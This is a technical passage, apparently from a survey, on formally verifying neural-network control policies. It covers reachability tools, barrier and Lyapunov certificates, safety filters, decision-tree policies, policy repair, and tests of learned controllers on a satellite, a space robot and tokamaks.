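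The networks in the competition have at most about 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Many of the policies described earlier are no larger. Network size limits these proofs less than the number of control steps, the size of the starting set and how narrowly the policy meets its specification. JuliaReach became much faster between 2025 and 2026, cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but Sasaki and colleagues found that the set of solved problems hardly changed.

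Many of the benchmark controllers, including the networks for the small vehicle, the pendulums and the airplane, learned from examples of another controller's actions. The results therefore concern neural controllers in general. A network trained by reinforcement learning could be harder to verify, because it has no smooth reference controller to imitate, but the competition does not test this.

### Training policies to be easier to prove

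In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to pass an obstacle and reach a goal after six seconds. The benchmark compares two reinforcement-learned policies, both with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. One policy had ordinary training. For the other, each training input was a small set of states around a given state, and the algorithm updated the weights using the whole set.

CORA proved the specification about 180 times faster for the set-trained policy than for the ordinary one, and CROWN-Reach about six times faster. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the ordinary policy and 25 for the set-trained one. JuliaReach and immrax proved the specification only for the set-trained policy. The comparison covers one pair of networks on one task, so it does not show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

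Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their experiments, policies trained against adversarial inputs improved only against the attack used in training, which fits the earlier finding that a policy can resist one attacker and still fail badly against another. Set-based training in the same experiments produced policies that tools could verify for large input errors.

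Shen and Chou make the size of the reachable set part of the training objective. Their tool, DiffReach, is differentiable, meaning that it can calculate how a small change in each weight would change the computed sets. Training then minimises

L = L_task + λ log(1 + W)

where L_task measures prediction or tracking error, W is the total width of the reachable sets along a run, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the main experiments, they trained controllers and models of the plant on recorded data instead of by reinforcement learning. The penalty made the reachable sets substantially tighter and only slightly reduced ordinary performance.

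At each control step, DiffReach bounds the network's output as a linear function of the same variables that describe the state. It then propagates the plant to the next control step, holding the action constant. According to Shen and Chou, earlier tools that combined Taylor models with CROWN typically reduced the state set to a box before bounding the network, which discards the links between state variables.

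For a simulated quadrotor, splitting the starting set into eight pieces reduced the volume of DiffReach's reachable sets by 70% but increased computing time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. On the same type of plant, immrax was slightly faster, but up to 95% of its reachable sets became infinitely large.

DiffReach also handled a swarm of six linked quadrotors with 72 state variables. It computed reachable sets for 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, in 0.2 seconds. In the position coordinates, these sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the region covered by 100,000 sampled runs. Sampling underestimates the true reachable set, so the computed sets are at most 37% too wide on average.

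Long horizons remained difficult. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, the median ratio of computed to sampled volume was 1.9 over the original horizon and 18.6 over a horizon five times as long. The second figure excludes the 42% of runs whose sets became infinite. With eight pieces, the ratio fell to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24%.

### Working backwards from failure

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability starts from the failure states and works backwards to find every state from which the plant could reach them. It stores a safety margin for each point on a grid of states. Let l(x) be positive for safe states and zero or negative for failures, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle. With k steps remaining, the margin is

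M(x, k) = the smaller of l(x) and the lowest M(x′, k − 1)

where x′ ranges over every next state that the allowed disturbances could produce, and M(x, 0) = l(x). Starting states with a positive margin are safe. The continuous-time version replaces this recursion with a differential equation.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability usually assumes that the controller knows the true state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, apply it to policies that receive an inaccurate estimate of the state. They fix the policy and treat the estimation error as a disturbance chosen to cause a failure.

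In the running example, an error e in the reading gives x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 0.7e(k). Suppose errors can be as large as 0.8 and the plant fails when x reaches 1 in either direction. One step before failure, the unsafe states are those at least 0.88 from the target, because 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1. The threshold is 0.64 two steps before failure and 0.16 three steps before. With four steps remaining, every state is unsafe, including x = 0. If errors stay below about 0.71, no starting state between −1 and 1 can reach failure.

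For a network, Lin and colleagues first use α,β-CROWN to bound the actions it can take at each grid point over all allowed errors. The backward calculation then assumes the worst action within those bounds. This can make a safe state look unsafe, but it can't make an unsafe state look safe unless there is numerical error in the grid calculation.

One of Lin and colleagues' case studies is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 metres from the centreline. They measured the network's errors on simulated runway images and set error limits that covered increasing shares of these images. The aircraft was verified safe over 20 seconds of taxiing with limits that covered up to 99.68% of the images.

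At 99.7% coverage, about one test image in 300 has an error larger than the proof allows. A single such error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, since the proof assumes the worst allowed error at every moment, but the guarantee no longer applies. The original controller was unsafe at this coverage, but the researchers repeated the calculation for other settings of the steering formula and found some that were safe.

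The second case study is a rover that navigates around obstacles in the dark. Its position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second until it switches on its headlights. The researchers compared a planning controller with a network trained to imitate it. The computed unsafe regions were larger for the network, partly because it imitated the planner imperfectly and partly because the bounds on its output were loose.

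In 10,000 simulated runs of the planner from each grid state, random estimation errors failed to reveal many of the unsafe states that the backward calculation found. The backward calculation also produced specific error sequences that led to collisions.

In a simpler rover task, Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets. NNV's unsafe region was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds, because the wrapping effect built up. A more precise NNV setting reduced the ratio at one second from 2.4 to 2.0 but became intractable for longer horizons. Their backward method avoids wrapping because it does not fit a box around a moving set.

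The drawback is the grid, which grows with the number of state variables just as a table of values does. The rover's three variables need a million grid points, and the competition's 12-variable quadrotor would need too many to be feasible.

### Policies with memory

For a policy with memory, a proof has to cover every memory that a real history could produce, and ideally no others.

Take the earlier policy that estimates the plant's coefficient from its last reading and action:

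a = (x_now − u_last) / x_last

It then applies u = −a · x_now. Without measurement error, every real history gives a = 1.2. A verifier that bounds the three quantities separately must also consider x_last = 0.1, u_last = −1 and x_now = 1, which give a = 20 and an action of −20. In the plant, an action of −1 from 0.1 leads to −0.88, not 1, so the verifier would report a dangerous action that can never occur.

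One solution is to keep each memory tied to the starting state that produced it. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) does this with hybrid zonotopes, which add on–off variables to the usual z variables. Each on–off variable records whether a ReLU unit is zero or positive. The resulting sets are exact, and the method can also work backwards from an unsafe region to the starting states that lead to it.

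The main example is a small system of two carts connected by springs, with eight memory units in the controller and four in the plant model. The analysis covers five time steps of 0.1 seconds, and all memory starts at zero. By the last step, nine ReLU units could be either zero or positive, which allows up to 512 combinations. For larger problems, a user can limit the number of binary variables and accept looser reachable sets. The plant model is a recurrent network trained on simulated data, so the exact sets describe that network and only approximate the motion of the carts.

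In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) estimate how often a policy fails instead of proving that it never does. They prove that computing the exact share of realistic memories that lead to a violation is #P-hard. Their method, RNN-ProVe, records pairs of states and memories during training and uses them to train a classifier that recognises realistic pairs. For a given state, it then draws random memories, discards those the classifier rejects, and counts how many of the rest lead to an unwanted action.

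In a navigation task on a 4 × 4 grid, 23.87% of unfiltered random memories led to a collision. Filtering reduced this to 1.42%, close to the 1.44% from a much slower method that used the exact set of possible memories. Most of the apparent failures therefore came from memories that the policy could never have.

The slower method took about 18 minutes on an 8 × 8 grid and exceeded its 45-minute limit on a 16 × 16 grid. RNN-ProVe took about 0.02 seconds on the largest grid and estimated a violation rate of 0.79%. The margin of error was 2.61 percentage points at 99% confidence, so the true rate could be as low as zero or as high as 3.4%.

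These percentages also give equal weight to every memory that passes the filter, although some may arise far more often than others. The classifier reflects only the histories seen in training, so it could wrongly reject memories produced by an unfamiliar plant. RNN-ProVe is limited to discrete states and actions, so it does not yet apply to a torque controller such as the RAPTOR quadrotor policy.

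### The conditions attached to a proof

The result of every reachability proof depends on the plant model, the limits on disturbances, the set of starting states and the time horizon.

The model includes the controller's timing. In the competition's single-pendulum benchmark, the network acts every 0.05 seconds, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the specification. With an action that changes continuously, immrax found a run in which the same network violates the specification by entering the required range too late. If the plant model is learned, the proof applies to that learned model. Shen and Chou suggest adding a measured bound on the model's error to the reachable sets, but the proof would then depend on how reliable that bound is.

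Disturbances include anything the policy does not control. In the competition's aircraft benchmark, a collision avoidance system issues advisories, and the pilot chooses from a short list of accelerations that comply. For an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second towards another about 130 feet below, CORA proved safety if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst one. Many of the other benchmarks include no disturbance. The small vehicle's model allows an acceleration error of at most 0.0001, far too little to represent wind or a slippery floor.

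The starting set has to include every state in which an operator might switch the policy on. A proof for the quadrotor's reduced starting ranges does not cover a launch from 0.1 metres to one side. An operator who relies on a proof therefore needs a way to check that the plant's state is in the starting set before switching the policy on.

The time horizon of a proof can be shorter than the task. The docking specification covers 40 seconds. The spacecraft starts at least 99 metres from its target and would travel at most about 20 metres in that time if it obeyed the speed limit, so even a successful proof would not cover the final approach.

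A proof can cover unlimited time if a later reachable set fits inside the starting set and every set in between is safe. In the running example, every state between −1 and 1 moves to a state between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step. The same argument then applies to every later step, as long as the plant and the disturbance limits stay the same.

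## Certificates, safety filters and policies built for proof

Reachability tools must bound the policy at every control step, and errors in those bounds can build up. A certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state. If that number changes in the right way at every possible step, the closed loop must be stable or safe, so a claim about all future steps reduces to conditions on a single step.

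### Conditions on a single step

A Lyapunov function V proves that the plant settles at a target state. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases with each control step. Engineers often compare it to energy the plant gradually loses.

For the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) with u = −0.7x, V = x² meets these conditions, because each step halves x and so cuts V to a quarter. Suppose a network replaces this rule, and a tool such as CROWN proves that its output is always within 0.1|x| of −0.7x. The next state is then within 0.1|x| of 0.5x, so each step shrinks |x| to at most 0.6 of its value and V to at most 0.36 of its value. The tool needs to bound the network only once for this to hold at every future step.

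To stay within 0.1|x|, the network must output exactly 0 at x = 0, which trained networks rarely do. With the fixed bound of 0.05 from the previous section, V is guaranteed to decrease only while |x| is above 0.1, so the proof establishes convergence only to the region where |x| is at most 0.1. Inside that region, the deviation could still grow, for example from 0.02 to 0.06. Designers therefore usually try to prove that the plant reaches a small region around the target.

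A barrier function h proves that the plant never enters an unsafe state. It is negative in every unsafe state and zero or positive wherever the plant may start. A common condition for digital controllers is

h(x(k+1)) ≥ ρ h(x(k)), with ρ between 0 and 1

If h starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative. With ρ = 0.5, the plant can lose at most half of its remaining margin in one step.

One function can also do both jobs. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use two thresholds, β and a larger α, and a minimum decrease ε:

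- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, V falls by at least ε in the next step.

A run starts with V at or below β, and V can only fall until the plant enters the goal, so the plant cannot reach an unsafe state before then. V has a lowest possible value, so it cannot fall forever and the plant must eventually reach the goal. The limit on how long this takes can be very loose. Mandal and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷, so if V could fall by 1 in total, the limit would be ten million steps, although most of their networks docked a simulated spacecraft in 50 to 60 steps on average.

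### Learning a certificate from counterexamples

For the one-number plant, x² is an easy guess. For harder plants, engineers traditionally designed certificates by hand or searched among polynomials. Mandal and colleagues instead train a second network to serve as V:

1. Train a policy by reinforcement learning.
2. Sample many states and adjust both networks until V meets its conditions at all of them.
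3. Use a sound and complete solver to search the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
4. If the solver finds one, add states near it to the samples and return to step 2. If none exists, the proof is finished.

The earlier policy outputs 0 for states between 0.90 and 0.91. The samples could easily miss this range, but the solver would return a state such as 0.905, where V = x² rises from 0.82 to 1.18. Retraining would then correct the policy as well as the certificate.

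Mandal and colleagues applied the method to the docking task from the reachability competition. Their policy has two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units each, and the certificate has two of 30 each. The spacecraft starts in a square centred on its target and must reach a central square 0.7 metres wide. It must obey the speed limit and stay within a metre of the starting square.

Ordinary training with PPO did not produce reliably safe policies. Mandal and colleagues ran 4,000 simulations for each of seven network sizes. Every network except the smallest docked in at least 99% of runs, but the share of safe runs ranged from 5% to 100%, with no clear link to size.

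With the basic certificate, only one of 25 attempts led to a proof within 12 hours. That proof covered the smallest starting square, which extended 1 metre from the target in each direction. The researchers then used a formula to set V's value in the goal and unsafe states, so the network had to learn V only for the states in between. This worked for squares extending up to 3 metres, although only two of five runs succeeded at that size.

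Chaining certificates together extended the area covered. An inner policy docks from a small square. The next policy starts from a larger square and only has to reach states from which the inner certificate guarantees docking, where the inner policy takes over. Five policies, each with its own certificate, covered a square extending 11 metres from the target. The fastest run took 5.7 hours in total and the average was 7.7 hours, but both figures count only the fastest of five runs at each earlier stage, so the full computation took longer.

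This proof covers the final approach, which the competition's 40-second specification does not reach. It does not cover the competition's starting positions, which are at least 70 metres away along each axis. It applies only to the five retrained policies, not to the policy that PPO originally produced.

In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), the same group (Mandal, Amir and colleagues) reports trying reachability methods on this task without success. Working forwards from the start, they could not find a sequence of sets that ended inside the goal. Working backwards from the goal, they had difficulty computing large enough sets of earlier states. They also divided the state space into cells and recorded which cells the spacecraft could move between in one step. Every cell had a path leading out of the region, and some paths formed loops.

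Many such paths do not correspond to any real run. One state in a cell may be reachable from the previous cell while a different state leads to the next cell, so the path joins pieces of two separate runs. Dividing the cells further did not remove the loops.

The group had partial success with k-induction, which covers several steps at a time and so allows the spacecraft to move away from its target for a while. For all positions up to 25 metres from the target along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 m/s, they proved that a measure of either distance or speed drops below its starting value within 12 steps. This implies that the spacecraft must eventually move closer, but not that it docks. To prove even this, they had to shrink the policy from 256 to 20 units per layer, replace tanh with ReLU and change the reward to favour more direct paths.

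*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most certification methods rely on solvers that scale poorly to deep networks, and that most assume the plant's equations are fully known. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) addresses the scaling problem with linear bounds, the same idea as in CROWN. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) drops the assumption that the equations are known. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models propose certificates, and a solver or the proof checker Lean verifies them. An incorrect proposal wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof, as long as the checker is sound and checks the right conditions.

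### Correcting actions during operation

When a policy is too large or complicated to prove safe, a designer can add a safety filter that checks each action before the plant receives it. The safety proof then covers only the filter and the plant, so the network can be any size.

A filter based on a barrier function solves a small optimisation problem at each step. In the form given by Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, it chooses the action u that minimises

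‖u − u_policy‖², subject to h(x(k+1)) ≥ ρ h(x(k))

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a projection, because it moves the policy's action to the nearest allowed one.

In the running example, let the safe range be −1 to 1 and ρ = 0.5. Near the upper limit, h = 1 − x, and the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5 − 0.7x. At x = 0.905 the faulty policy outputs 0, which would take the plant to 1.086. The filter lowers the action to −0.134, which takes the plant to 0.953. The correct action, −0.7x, always satisfies the condition, so the filter changes only the faulty actions, and the designer doesn't need to know where the fault is.

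Other filters switch to a backup controller that engineers have already proved safe. Suppose the backup is u = −0.7x. Before each step, the filter predicts where the network's action would take the plant. If the predicted state is between −1 and 1, the network keeps control, because the backup could still take over safely from there. Otherwise the backup takes over before the network's action is applied. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* (2024) describes software that generates such checks from a formal model of the plant, along with a proof that they match the model.

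When a policy chooses from a short list of actions, engineers usually call the filter that blocks unsafe ones a shield. Suppose the only actions in the running example are −0.1, 0 and 0.1. Beyond x = 0.5, the plant moves further from the target even with the action −0.1, because 1.2x − 0.1 is greater than x. A shield that checked only the next state would still allow +0.1 at x = 0.45, which takes the plant to 0.64. The plant then leaves the safe range within seven steps, whatever the policy does. The shield therefore has to treat every state beyond 0.5 as unsafe, which leaves −0.1 as the only allowed action at x = 0.45.

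Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use the term "losing set" for the states from which failure is unavoidable. Their example is a car already going too fast to brake before an obstacle. Computing this set exactly can be intractable, so a practical shield needs a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it, and will block some harmless actions. Running a shield also takes computing time. Kresse and colleagues describe a 2024 method that uses verification before deployment to find the regions where a policy may go wrong, so the shield needs to run only there.

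### What a filter depends on

An engineer who uses a filter still has to prove that its barrier function, backup controller or losing set is correct for the real plant. If the coefficient in the running example rises from 1.2 to 1.8, a filter that still uses the old model will allow the action −0.7x, which no longer keeps the plant in the safe range. The monitors that Mitsch describes can also check whether the plant and its surroundings still match the model, which could reveal such a change.

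If the sensor can read 0.05 too low, the plant in the example can drift up to 0.07 beyond the filter's limit. The designer would then have to set the filter's limit at 0.93 to protect a true limit of 1.

The filter cannot help once no safe action remains. If a gust pushes the plant with limited actions from 0.45 to 0.6, the barrier condition has no solution, so the designer must decide in advance what the filter will do in that case. A proof that the filter always finds a safe action therefore needs a limit on disturbances.

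Filters can also reduce performance. With ρ = 0.5, a plant at x = 0 can move at most 0.5 in one step, although every state up to 1 is safe. Mitsch points out that shielding during training restricts learning to options that engineers have already verified. Yang and colleagues add that a filter can prevent a humanoid robot from discovering new or more efficient movements.

### Building the filter into training

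If a policy always trains with a filter, it may learn actions that are safe only because the filter corrects them. Yang and colleagues therefore use the filter but also reduce the policy's reward when its proposed action violates the barrier condition, with a larger reduction when the filter makes a larger change.

To make training fast, they use a continuous-time condition, ∇h · v ≥ −αh, where v is the commanded velocity and α limits how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle. When the policy's v violates this condition, the nearest allowed velocity has a simple formula:

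v_safe = v − (∇h · v + αh) ∇h / ‖∇h‖²

The simulator can compute this in thousands of parallel runs without an optimiser. Because the robot acts at intervals, h can fall slightly below the level that the continuous-time condition guarantees. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on this shortfall that shrinks with the control interval, and suggest that intervals of 0.01 seconds or less are usually short enough.

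They tested the method on a simulated robot that moves around obstacles to a goal. The table shows success rates in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | With filter in operation | Without filter in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained without one. The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the last column. Adding the filter to the penalty raised the success rate by 0.8 percentage points, too small a difference to be reliable with 1,000 environments. The filter's contribution was clearer when the researchers added random disturbances to the motion. Without a runtime filter, the policy trained with both then reached 91.7%, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained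 with the penalty alone.

Yang and colleagues also trained a real humanoid robot this way and ran it without a filter. It avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 0.3 metres high, which a policy trained without the barrier terms could not do. They left out the runtime filter partly because noisy estimates of the robot's state make such filters hard to use on hardware. Without the filter, the safety guarantee no longer applies, and the evidence for the deployed policy comes from tests. The obstacle barrier also relies on a simplified model in which the policy sets the robot's horizontal velocity directly, so it does not cover falls.

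### Decision trees

Another approach is to use a policy whose form makes proof easier, such as a decision tree. The tree selects an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the pole's angle is above a certain value. In the simplest trees, each series of results corresponds to a box of states that all receive the same action, so a verification tool doesn't have to bound the outputs of a neural network.

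Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, train a network first and then extract a tree from it. They run the current tree, record what the network would have done in each state, and train a new tree on these examples. They give the most weight to states where a wrong action would lose the most reward. With this weighting, a tree that played the video game Pong perfectly had 769 nodes instead of 7,967.

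Proofs for these trees took seconds. For pole balancing, a tree with a single question earned the maximum reward, and a solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for ten steps under a linear approximation of the plant. Bastani and colleagues needed under three seconds per state to check how much the input can change before the Pong tree changes its action. For a network, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the same five states and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

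Extracting a decision tree from a neural network can introduce new errors. In a simplified version of Pong, a solver found a starting state from which the tree missed the ball but the original network did not. Bastani and colleagues found the faulty decision by hand, added one node to the tree and proved that the new version never loses.

They also tried to prove that a pole-balancing policy was stable, but neither the network nor its tree was stable. The reward only required the pole to stay up, not to settle. They eventually proved stability for a tree that imitated a classical controller, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

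More recent work trains trees directly and uses failed proofs to improve them. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) computes the reachable sets of a tree trained with PPO. If a set touches an unsafe state, the method traces the set back several steps and starts half of the new training episodes from there. It then checks the retrained tree.

On a task where a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every starting position. Earlier proofs had covered only 15% to 30% of these positions. Some runs started from pruned and unpruned copies of the same tree, so the runs are not fully independent.

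The method was less successful on pole balancing. Retraining raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the goal was 200. No tree with near-maximum reward passed the full check, and one such tree was proved safe for only 27 steps. A tree that fails the check may still be safe, because the tool over-approximates the plant's motion.

### Piecewise linear policies

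A tree with one action per box needs many boxes to approximate a smooth control rule. *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a separate linear rule in each box. During training, a network receives only the box that contains the state and outputs the coefficients of that box's rule. After training, the engineer can write down one rule per box and discard the network. Reachability tools can then follow the policy exactly, so the only over-approximation comes from the plant's dynamics.

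Linear rules greatly reduced the number of boxes. Pole balancing needed 16, compared with 254 when each box had a constant action. Rewards were similar to those of ordinary networks, but training took 6% to 30% longer on the four tasks for which Tian and colleagues report times.

The tool that analysed piecewise linear policies completed the proof in all 26 test cases. Two other tools analysed ordinary networks trained for the same tasks. Polar completed 20 proofs and Verisig 2.0 completed nine, partly because Verisig does not support ReLU. In the most extreme case, the proof took 3.3 seconds for the piecewise linear policy and 24 minutes for an ordinary network with Verisig.

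The hardest task was a quadrotor with 12 state variables. The tools for ordinary networks covered only two control steps in two hours, while the new tool covered 15 in under 18 minutes. However, the quadrotor policy used only one box, so a single linear rule was enough to earn the required reward. In a two-variable example with four boxes, the rules were nearly the same, with slopes differing by less than 10%. These proofs may have been easy partly because the tasks did not need a complicated policy.

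### Repairing a policy that fails

Retraining a policy after a failed proof can break parts that worked before. Kresse and colleagues developed ReachECO, which changes only the decisions that prevent a proof. It applies to policies that divide the state space into small cells and use one action in each. The researchers use reinforcement learning to train such policies as logic circuits with rounded inputs and outputs.

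ReachECO computes reachable sets forwards until one of them touches an unsafe or losing state. It then looks for a different action with a safe continuation, going back one step at a time if it is too late to avoid the failure. A solver combines the changes so that no cell needs two different actions. The tool then checks the repaired policy. Any policy that passes is safe under the stated plant model, but the tool may stop without finding a repair.

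In a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five policies and proved that the repaired policies would never hit the car in front, over any length of time. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. When the losing set was supplied in advance, the tool took 2 seconds and changed about 8% of the policy's actions. Two retraining methods also ended in a proof, but one took 25 seconds and changed 97% of the actions, and the other took 1,760 seconds and changed 48%. The task assumes that the car in front drives at constant speed, so the proof does not cover sudden braking.

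On the docking task, Kresse and colleagues proved that three policies dock the spacecraft safely from a region that includes all of the competition's starting positions and is much larger than the one Mandal and colleagues covered. The proof follows the spacecraft for more than 850 steps, until it docks. One policy needed no repair, another needed changes in five cells, and the third needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The proof does not show whether the competition's own network is safe, because that network is a different policy.

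In a third task, steering a car past obstacles, the original policy had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the reachability check found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new policy passed the check. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the changes removed a rare real failure or only compensated for over-approximation in the check.

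### What simpler policies give up

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues observe in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) that the growing complexity of learned policies has made new uses of robots possible, but also seems to limit how far people can trust them. If so, simplifying a policy to make it easier to prove properties of it could remove the main reason for using a network. The table compares the simpler policies with ordinary networks.

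| Simpler policy | Task | Reward, compared with a network | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 3 nodes | Pole balancing | 200 against 200 | 10 steps, 1.5 s |
| Tree, 769 nodes | Pong | 21 against 21 | Robustness at one state, under 3 s |
| Tree, 9,757 nodes | Running cheetah | 4,014 against 4,189 | None reported |
| 16 linear rules | Pole balancing | Similar | 151 s |
| 1 linear rule | Quadrotor | Similar | 15 steps, 1,054 s |
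| Logic circuits after repair | Docking | 2.99 to 3.07 against 3.10 | Until docked, 0.25 to 1.1 hours |

The largest loss of reward in the table is about 4%, so the objection has little support on these tasks. But some of them can be solved with one question or one linear rule, so they never needed a large network. Rajeswaran and colleagues similarly found that linear policies did well on the standard robot tasks. The harder cheetah task needed a tree of nearly 10,000 nodes. None of the tasks with a closed-loop proof involves camera images or a policy that adapts to very different machines.

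Simplifying the policy also removes only one obstacle to proof. König and colleagues could follow their pole-balancing trees exactly, but the over-approximation of the plant still built up, even with only four state variables. Kresse and colleagues report that logic circuits had already matched ordinary networks at controlling a simulated humanoid, but their own proofs cover only plants with few variables. Replacing the network would therefore not be enough to make a proof feasible for a humanoid with these tools.

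A designer can also train a network and then deploy a simpler policy extracted from it, such as a decision tree. In pole-balancing tests by Bastani and colleagues in 2018, a tree extracted from a network scored the full 200 points, while a tree trained directly with an earlier method scored only 104 after 200,000 runs. König and colleagues show that newer methods can train good trees directly, so a network is no longer always needed, even for training.

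The rewards in the table come from the policies' training conditions, so a designer who replaces a network with a tree has to repeat the tests in new conditions. For tasks that require a large network, a safety filter is more practical if engineers can find a barrier function or backup controller that works for the real plant.

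## Records from controllers on real equipment

Operation on a real machine involves its actual sensors, delays and wear, unlike simulations and proofs. Published records range from a fifth of a second at a time in a fusion experiment to more than four years in a chemical plant. The table compares five controllers, all trained in simulation before they controlled the machine.

| Equipment | What the policy sets | Published operation | What could take over | Takeovers reported |
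|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnoCube satellite | Torque of three wheels | Experiments of up to 15 minutes | Software that shuts the policy off | None |
| Astrobee robot | Force and torque | About 7 minutes | The usual controller, automatically | One in eight manoeuvres |
| EXL-50U fusion device | Voltage of one coil | More than ten discharges, 200 ms in one case | The usual controller, after a set time | Only the planned ones |
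| X-62A aircraft | Flight manoeuvres | 21 test flights by 2024 | Automatic limits and a safety pilot | None by the pilots |
| ENEOS distillation column | Two valves | More than four years | Plant safety systems and operators | None in the first 35 days |

### Two tests in space

Two German universities developed InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that launched in January 2025. It turns by speeding up or slowing down three motor-driven flywheels, called reaction wheels. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a network with three hidden layers of 64 units to control the wheels. The network takes as input two successive states of the satellite and the network's own last action. During training, they varied the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15% and added sensor noise based on measurements in a vacuum chamber.

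In orbit, the wheels behaved in ways the simulator did not include. After power-on, each wheel did not respond to commands for a random time of up to about 20 seconds. Near zero speed, a wheel sometimes stopped responding for several seconds and then jumped. The researchers chose not to add these effects to the simulator because they wanted to see whether the policy would work without further training.

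The controller worked in orbit, but the satellite took longer to settle than in simulation. In a series of seven turns, it took 44 to 96 seconds to settle within 1 degree of its target on every axis, with an average of 66. The same turns took 14 to 38 seconds in simulation, with an average of 34. In a second series of six more varied turns, the average was 87 seconds in orbit and 50 in simulation, although one turn was faster in orbit. Once settled, the satellite stayed within 1 degree in both simulation and orbit. The simulator therefore predicted the final accuracy well but underestimated the average settling time by almost half.

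The accuracy figures come from the same gyroscopes that the policy reads. The satellite had no precise external reference, so if the gyroscopes drifted, it could point away from its target and the data would not show it.

InnoCube's conventional controller settled within 1 degree in only three of the seven turns and two of the six. But its designers had tuned it for a mission that required pointing only to within 17 degrees, and nobody retuned it for the comparison. The result does not show that the learned policy would beat a conventional controller designed for the same accuracy.

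The Astrobee test was shorter and included a failure. Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 centimetres wide, that flies around the International Space Station using electric fans. In an experiment called APIARY, Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) replaced the robot's usual motion controller with a PPO policy trained with random goals and, in some experiments, random masses.

In May 2025 the policy attempted eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. On the first docking attempt, the position error exceeded a preset threshold, and the software automatically switched to the usual controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator started a second attempt, which succeeded. Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause of the failure from the available data, but they suspect that the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong.

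The learned policy was also less accurate than the usual controller, but it met Astrobee's criteria for completing a move. Chapin and colleagues compared the policy's real flight with a simulation of the usual controller under ideal conditions, so part of the difference may come from the simulator and not the policy.

### Steady errors in plasma control

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic coils confine a hot plasma for fusion research. In 2022, Degrave and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to control all 19 coils of the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. The policy reads 92 measurements and sets the coil voltages 10,000 times a second (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*). Each experiment, or discharge, lasts one to two seconds. During training, the plasma's resistivity and pressure varied from episode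 to episode.

These policies held many plasma shapes on the real machine, including two separate plasmas in the chamber at once. However, they left a persistent error in the plasma current. A small constant difference between plant and simulator is enough to cause this kind of error. In the running example, suppose the real plant adds 0.05 at every step. With u = −0.7x, the loop becomes

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.05

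and x settles at 0.1 instead of 0. If the controller also subtracts 0.1 times the running sum of x, that sum grows until it reaches 0.5, where the extra term exactly cancels the offset and x returns to 0. This is the integral term of a PID controller.

A feedforward policy cannot compute a running sum of its errors because its output depends only on the current inputs. Tracey and colleagues therefore gave it the average error so far as an extra input, which greatly reduced the error in simulation. A network with memory could learn to compute the sum, but they thought it was more likely to overfit to the simulator. Separately, a stricter reward reduced the average error in the plasma's shape from 0.57 to 0.20 centimetres on a simple simulated task. They report that new experiments on TCV confirmed the improvements.

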